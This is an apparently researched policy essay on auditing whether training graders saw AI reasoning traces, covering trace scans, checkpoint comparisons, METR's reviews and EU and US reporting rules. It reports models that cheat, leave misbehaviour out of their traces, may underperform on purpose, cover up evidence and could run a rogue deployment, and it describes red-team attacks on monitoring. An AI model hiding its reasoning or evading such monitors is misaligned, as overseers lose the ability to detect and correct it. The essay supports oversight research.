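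Even a trivial change in wording can alter a borderline score. A reviewer who inserts an admission to test whether a grader penalises it should therefore also test a harmless sentence of similar length. If both insertions lower the score equally, the content of the admission probably isn't the reason.

The same method works on filters for supervised fine-tuning, where the reviewer would check whether the filter still keeps the example. The method can't detect spillover, because in that case the reward doesn't depend on the trace, but the reviewer could hold the trace fixed and insert the admission into the output instead. A large drop in the score would reveal a penalty on the output that might spill over to the trace.

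### Scanning every input

An automated scan can cover a whole training run, so it avoids the main weakness of sampling. OpenAI used one on past runs to find reasoning it had accidentally graded. Little is public about how the scan works, and outsiders would need to know how often it misses graded reasoning before they could rely on a scan that finds none.

The simplest scan would compare each grader input with the trace from the same episode and flag any long passage that appears in both. It would raise false alarms when the model repeats part of its reasoning in its answer, and would miss a trace that another model had summarised before the grader read it. In a test run, a developer could also insert a random string into each trace and search the grader inputs for it. This would catch verbatim copying but not a summary that left out the string.

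An outside reviewer could measure the miss rate without seeing the scanner's code by planting traces in some inputs and counting how many the scan misses. The planted cases should include summaries and fragments of traces, since a scanner that finds every complete trace may do much worse on those.

All of these checks depend on complete and accurate logs. A developer that never stored its grader inputs can't sample them later, and a reviewer has to trust that the stored inputs are the ones used in training. Models may also make the logs less reliable. METR argued on 6 October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should therefore treat the tools that record model activity as security-critical infrastructure.

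### Comparing versions of the model

The checks on graders show what training rewarded. To find out how training changed the traces, a reviewer needs raw traces from before and after, and usually also checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training.

Davies and Bearman argue that outsiders need access to raw traces before they can verify developers' other claims about monitorability. Google DeepMind, for example, has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but that its traces remain legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. A third party can't reproduce the scores behind such a claim without the traces. Davies and Bearman accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold traces from the public, since competitors could train on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information. These reasons don't rule out giving a qualified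 reviewer access.

The reviewer would give both checkpoints the same tasks, with the same settings, and compare how often each mentions its misbehaviour. The comparison should include only attempts in which the model misbehaved. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the earlier checkpoint cheats 100 times and mentions it in 90 of the traces, while the later one cheats 20 times and mentions it in 10. The later checkpoint mentions 50% of its cheating, down from 90%. Counting all attempts would show a fall from 9% to 1%, mostly because the later checkpoint cheats less. With only 20 cases, the later checkpoint's true share could plausibly lie between 27% and 73%, so the reviewer would want more attempts or tasks that provoke more cheating.

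This comparison can show that a change happened during a stage of training, but not which signal caused it, because the stage may also have made the model more capable, shortened its traces or penalised admissions in its output. Comparing several checkpoints would help narrow down the cause. If the model became less open soon after developers introduced a faulty grader, and stopped changing after they removed it, the grader would be a likely cause, provided little else changed on the same dates.

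Outsiders could also compare tasks. If the model's openness falls by 20 percentage points on office tasks, where a grader saw the reasoning traces, and by 5 points on software engineering, where no grader did, the exposure may account for the 15-point difference, assuming openness would otherwise have fallen equally in both. If concealment spreads from office tasks to software engineering, the comparison will understate the damage.

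Retraining from the earlier checkpoint without the suspected signal gives the best evidence of whether that signal was the cause. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.4 Instant. Reviewers could rarely insist on this for the largest models because of the cost, though repeating only the affected stage would be cheaper than repeating the whole run.

### What METR has been allowed to see

OpenAI's assurances to METR about GPT-5 in August 2025 covered only one kind of training on reasoning traces, direct pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. METR also had access to traces, and it reports that an AI review of them caught many cases of cheating and helped to show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But METR relied on OpenAI's answers about training to increase its confidence in such monitoring results, so using the results to verify those answers would be circular. METR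 redacted some details of the answers from its public report.

METR (2025) received the unredacted text of Anthropic's October 2025 pilot risk report and an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic also answered questions in writing, and key employees gave interviews. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see. Interviews are a good way to clear up an ambiguous policy, such as Anthropic's position on Opus 4's traces, but they can't reveal an error that nobody at the company has noticed.

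The review of Opus 4.6 illustrates this limit. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and other materials. In March METR reviewed a later version of the report and found its evidence generally clear, though it wanted more analysis in places. In April Anthropic disclosed that a second, larger error had exposed Opus 4.6's traces to reward code. If Anthropic didn't know about the error in March, interviews could not have revealed it, but a sample of grader inputs might have. By Anthropic's later estimate, exposed traces had influenced the training signal in 0.2% of the model's episodes, so a random sample of about 1,500 inputs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from those episodes.

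METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic presumably didn't want. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, the one on misalignment on 20 October and the one on automated research on 5 November. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR's position in October as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR's agreement about the risk doesn't verify the revised figures on exposed traces, which also appeared in the August report, especially if Anthropic's argument still relies little on traces.

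METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered more companies. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR could read the models' chains of thought and wrote a private report for each company. METR needed the companies' approval to publish private evidence, so a company could keep a fact out of the public report.

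METR has also had more practical access. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in October METR and Redwood Research reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A company that can let outsiders probe its live monitoring for three weeks should also be able to let them run a trace-replacement test on old episodes.

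As part of its recommendations on loss-of-control risks, METR now proposes to assess whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. This would require at least some of the training records described above. METR's latest work with Anthropic shows that a company will share internal data over a sustained period. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed data from about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. A similar redaction could remove the total number of episodes from an audit of graders, making its percentages hard to interpret.

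### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models. This access would be better for checking graders than reviewing a finished report, because an evaluator who finds a leak during training can still prevent most of the damage.

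The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. The objection is reasonable, since a consultancy that published something damaging could lose that other business as well as the evaluation contract. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free access to models, which it also uses for research. Its independence is better protected, but it still needs the companies' cooperation.

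Anthropic set out more detailed terms in a blog post on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report on these terms.
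- Evaluators in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
- METR is in the third, which has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

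Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without the architecture, METR couldn't directly check a figure for opaque serial depth. A sample of grader inputs could also have gaps if any training tasks came from customers' conversations.

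These terms followed a dispute over who would control what reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's post, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Experts also told Reuters they were concerned about the reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

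Whether METR's new access includes grader inputs depends on whether Anthropic's risk assessment teams can open them. If it does, a useful audit would be quick. Reading 3,000 inputs at a minute each would take 50 hours, or just over a working day for each of the six METR employees. METR could then publish the sample size and the number of traces it found, which would be of little use to a competitor.

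## Do laws and commitments require such reports, and what incentives would they create?

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York don't expressly require developers to report whether graders read their models' reasoning traces. European regulators could probably ask for this information. In the two American states, a developer would mostly be bound by the promises in its own safety plan. A duty to report could help developers trust each other to keep reasoning readable, but a badly designed one would favour developers that don't check for their own errors.

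### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the training methods, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer that deliberately rewarded some property of the reasoning trace, as DeepSeek did with R1, should arguably mention it here. But the list doesn't include reasoning traces, and a developer could describe its reinforcement learning in general terms and claim to have complied. Accidental grading of the trace is even harder to place under any item on the list, because nobody designed the model to optimise for it.

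Some open-weight developers don't have to produce this documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the rules, refers to the exception in Article 53(2), which covers models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four further duties, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. None of these duties requires them to describe training pressures. Accidental grading wouldn't count as a serious incident, since the Act defines such incidents by the harm they cause, such as a death or the disruption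 of critical infrastructure.

### The Code of Practice

A developer can meet these duties by following a code drafted by independent experts, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as voluntary. Regulators presume that a developer following the code complies with the Act, while other developers have to prove compliance another way.

The code's Safety and Security chapter addresses the subject more directly than the Act does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must submit a Model Report before release and update it as risks change. The report must describe at a high level how the developer trained the model and how this differed from the training of its other models. It should also cover developments that affect how well safety measures work, and the code gives the example of a chain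 of thought that has become less legible to monitors. A signatory in OpenAI's position would therefore have good reason to tell the AI Office about a decline like Astra's, but it would not have to list the rewards that might have caused it.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as a possible safety mitigation. This may be the best legal basis for asking developers about their graders. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations are effective. A developer that relies on monitoring reasoning traces could hardly do this without knowing whether training had penalised candid ones. Developers would have less to explain if their safety argument didn't depend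 on traces, as Anthropic's mostly didn't in April 2026.

The code also asks signatories to give independent evaluators access to a model's most capable version on the market, along with its chains of thought if it has any. Evaluators could use this access to measure monitorability, but they couldn't check a claim about grading because the access doesn't include the inputs to graders.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information from developers, evaluate models itself and, in serious cases, order a recall. It could probably demand a list of graders and a sample of their inputs if it needed them to assess compliance. Whether anyone would think to ask depends on its staff. When the code came out in July 2025, the chairs of the group that drafted this chapter warned that the AI Office had excellent people but too few. They wanted 100 staff in its safety unit and a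 separate team to follow technical developments, which no one had been assigned to do. They also proposed reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. A review would be an obvious time to add a question about graders.

The public might still learn little. The Act protects trade secrets in what developers submit. The code doesn't require developers to publish their full Model Reports, only summaries, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

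### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also release a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Neither document has to cover training signals. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

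SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model hiding sabotage by leaving it out of its reasoning trace might qualify, but the training error that taught it to do so would not, even if the developer had known about the error for months.

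The law has more force where a developer has made its own commitments, because the developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its published framework. If a developer states in its framework that no grader reads reasoning traces, accidentally exposing traces to a grader could break the law. A framework that doesn't mention graders creates no such risk, so a cautious lawyer would advise against mentioning them.

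New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act doesn't expressly cover pressures on reasoning either. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they will have no reason to examine graders unless the framework mentions them. An audit of the evidence behind a developer's claims about risk could examine much more.

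The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker still. The Associated Press, in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", describes it as voluntary. Its reported terms are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which is specific to reasoning traces. A company could let its auditor read grader inputs, but nobody could require it to.

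The table compares the four instruments with the most detailed reporting rules.

| Instrument | Expressly required | What a regulator could request | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation of training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for | A list of graders and samples of their inputs, if needed to assess compliance | Any duty specific to traces |
| EU Code of Practice | A high-level account of training; news that traces have become less legible; evaluators' access to traces | The details behind a Model Report | Which signals read traces, and in what share of episodes |
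| California's SB 53 | A risk framework, transparency reports and incident reports | Evidence that the developer followed its own framework | Training signals and grading errors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents, with faster incident reports | Similar evidence | Training signals and grading errors |

### From voluntary reporting to binding rules

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, September 2025) discusses how governments and companies could keep models' reasoning readable. Its main concern is new architectures that reason without human language and might perform as well at lower cost. Every developer might be better off if all of them kept reasoning readable, but each might give it up for fear that competitors would do so first.

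The paper considers voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The right choice depends on the "monitorability tax", which is the cost to a developer of preserving monitorability compared with the benefit to society. If the tax is low, companies might agree among themselves. If it is higher, a government could require sufficiently advanced models to have monitorable traces, or refuse to buy models that don't. If it is so high that research would move abroad, countries would need an agreement, probably including the United States and China. The paper also outlines ways to verify compliance under each option.

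The three don't claim to know which option is needed. They recommend steps that would be worthwhile whatever the size of the tax. Developers should improve monitorability evaluations and publish the results in system cards. Governments should build the capacity to verify compliance with possible future rules. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control new architectures in case they replace the old ones. None of these steps is a report on training pressures, though a government able to verify an architecture could probably also check what a grader had received.

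Nobody knows how high the tax is. When the team informally asked some technical AI safety researchers, their answers varied enormously, but the median guess was that models reasoning in their internal states would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reached roughly human level. If that guess is even roughly right, a voluntary agreement on architecture would probably not survive. A temporary agreement could also make things worse. If companies abandoned it together after a few years, they could apply huge amounts of accumulated computing power to the new designs at once, and capabilities might jump dangerously.

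Keeping graders away from reasoning traces seems much less burdensome. Redwood Research estimated that a process to catch most accidental grading would take a couple of weeks of work, and several developers already try to avoid such grading. The larger drawback is that developers would give up any safety or performance gains from supervising the reasoning, and the size of those gains is unknown. Still, a voluntary commitment seems more realistic for graders than for architecture. Korbak draws a similar distinction in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, saying that most policies involve complex trade-offs but that better measurement is a fairly safe bet.

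### Reassuring competitors

Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure could ease this coordination problem. Regular reports would assure each developer that its competitors are also making sacrifices to preserve monitorability, and would make it embarrassing to let monitorability decline.

A simple model shows when this could work. Suppose there are two developers. If both keep their models' reasoning readable, each gains $B$ from the lower risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. Keeping it readable costs $t$. A developer that drops it while the other doesn't takes business worth $k$ from its competitor. If a developer thinks there is a probability $p$ that the other will keep its reasoning readable, it does better by doing the same when

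$$pB - t - (1-p)k > pk$$

which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{t+k}{B}$$

With $B = 10$, $t = 2$ and $k = 5$, each developer must be more than 70% confident that the other won't defect. If a developer starts at 50%, a credible report could change its decision. But if $k$ is 9, the required confidence exceeds 100%, so no report could be enough. The developers would then need a rule that penalized defection. This is why the size of the tax matters so much to Delaney and colleagues.

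Disclosure can also lower $p$. If a developer reports that its new model is much harder to monitor, competitors learn that it has stopped making sacrifices to preserve monitorability, or at least that those sacrifices are no longer working. The main real case so far is Astra, which OpenAI released despite a decline in monitorability. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's report of the decline drew considerable scrutiny, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, who pressed Sam Altman for a risk assessment. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough, which seems right. This one case can't show whether OpenAI would have let monitorability fall further if it hadn't had to report it, or how competitors reacted.

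A report on graders would only partly reassure competitors. It would show that another developer was also giving up rewards on the reasoning trace, but not that it was giving up a more efficient architecture or shorter reasoning. Davies and Bearman limit their argument to American developers, but an American company that fully trusted its domestic rivals might still worry about DeepSeek or Alibaba.

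### Punishing those who search hardest

Suppose one developer accidentally exposes traces in 2% of its training episodes, finds nine-tenths of the cases and reports 1.8%. Another exposes traces in 8%, finds a tenth of the cases and reports 0.8%. The second developer has four times as much exposure but reports less than half the first developer's figure. If customers, journalists or regulators compare the published figures, developers can most easily improve theirs by searching less.

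There is some evidence of this problem. OpenAI learned of its errors because it built a system to look for them, and Anthropic found more leaks as it kept looking. Both then received critical headlines, which developers with nothing to report avoided. But the criticism hasn't stopped either company from disclosing errors, even though no law expressly required it. They may be unusual, and nobody can observe the errors that other companies chose not to look for.

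One reply is to protect developers that report their own errors, as American aviation has long done for pilots. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. Davies and Bearman mention aviation and nuclear power as precedents for disclosing cases in which a model evaded its monitor in real use. They gave that disclosure 18 points out of 25, more than they gave disclosure of pressure on the trace, but expect developers to resist it. The EU code already contains a mild form of protection, since its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The same principle could apply to grading errors, which are less serious and so easier to forgive.

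Protection from fines doesn't prevent bad publicity, however, and it wouldn't make a developer look for exposures it would rather not know about. A duty to search therefore seems necessary. The developer would have to scan its grader inputs, test the scan on planted traces and report how many the scan missed. In the example above, readers would then know that the second developer's scan catches only a tenth of exposures and could estimate the true figure at about 8%. A regulator could penalise developers for skipping the search or doing it carelessly, but not for errors they report honestly. Small developers might only have to read a random sample, in line with the code's principle that smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply.

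Employees could also provide a check, because an engineer may know about a leak that the company would rather not investigate. The chairs of the EU drafting group recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers in AI companies, with anonymous communication and clear rules about disclosing trade secrets. California's law already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but a small grading error would rarely count as one.

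These replies remain untested in AI. The aviation example is encouraging, but a pilot who reports a mistake doesn't usually reveal anything useful to a competing airline.

### Penalties for precise claims

Laws against false statements can encourage developers to make vague ones. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The claim "no grader received any trace" could turn out to be false because of one logging error, while "we aim to avoid significant pressure on reasoning" is almost impossible to refute. OpenAI's statement about Astra falls between the two. Its hedges may reflect honest uncertainty, but a company concerned only with legal liability would probably choose similar words.

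California reduces this problem by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had scanned its grader inputs before making a precise claim would have a good defence if it later found an error. A regulator could also help by asking fixed questions, such as whether any reward model received text from the reasoning field, and accepting "we don't know" as an answer. Developers could then admit what they don't know and still be precise about what they do. OpenAI answered such a checklist for METR, so the format is practical, but there is no evidence yet that it makes public statements more precise.

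### When a ban replaces the goal

Governments or companies could go beyond disclosure and forbid graders from reading traces. Developers might then treat compliance as proof that their models were monitorable, even though the ban would not address known threats such as hidden reasoning and spillover. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another threat the ban would not address, a reward that doesn't match what the developer wanted.

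An alternative to requiring disclosure is to regulate the result of training. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, opens with a proposal that companies should use a model internally only if it can't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when testers try hard to help it succeed. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal states that people can't read.) A company could train on reasoning traces or change the model's architecture as long as the model still couldn't complete the tasks undetected. If the model succeeded, the company could improve its monitor or undo whatever had made the traces less informative.

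One reply in the discussion is that such a rule would be hardest to enforce when it mattered. The dispute would begin after the company had spent heavily on a model that many of its staff wanted to release, and it would depend on judgements such as how hard the testers should have tried. Repeating the training would be extremely expensive, so the company would be tempted to patch the model with some fine-tuning and declare the problem solved. The tests would also cover only a few known kinds of misbehaviour. The original poster answered that it is easier to stop a harmful technique once there is clear evidence against it. But that evidence may arrive late, because a new architecture might only slightly speed up a model's progress at reasoning without a written trace. The effect might become visible only after several generations, when the company could be too committed to change course.

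Both sides have a point. If OpenAI's account of Astra is right, a ban on direct grading would probably not have prevented the decline. But Astra was released even though the decline had been measured.

The result-based proposal would itself need information about training pressures. Its author suggests testing how well a model could learn to evade a monitor by training it to do so, with about as much pressure as the developer had put on its traces. Testers can't match that pressure unless the developer discloses it.

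Another participant would rather have companies publish how monitorable their internally used models are than make them meet a threshold. A third party would check the methods and the unredacted results. Without a threshold, companies would have less reason to manipulate the tests and could include experimental ones that aren't yet reliable enough to base a rule on.

Redwood Research's proposal on architecture would start the argument earlier by having companies publish, in advance, the evidence they would need before concluding that a new design doesn't harm monitorability, and how they would weigh monitorability against performance. They would also disclose roughly what share of their research computing and staff was going into such designs. Reviews would take place about every six months and include internal prototypes, partly because a design is easier to abandon before the company has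 built its best model on it. A similar policy could cover graders. Before training, a developer would state which training signals may be based on the trace and what change in monitorability would make it stop. Its staff could then cite that commitment when the finished model was awaiting release.
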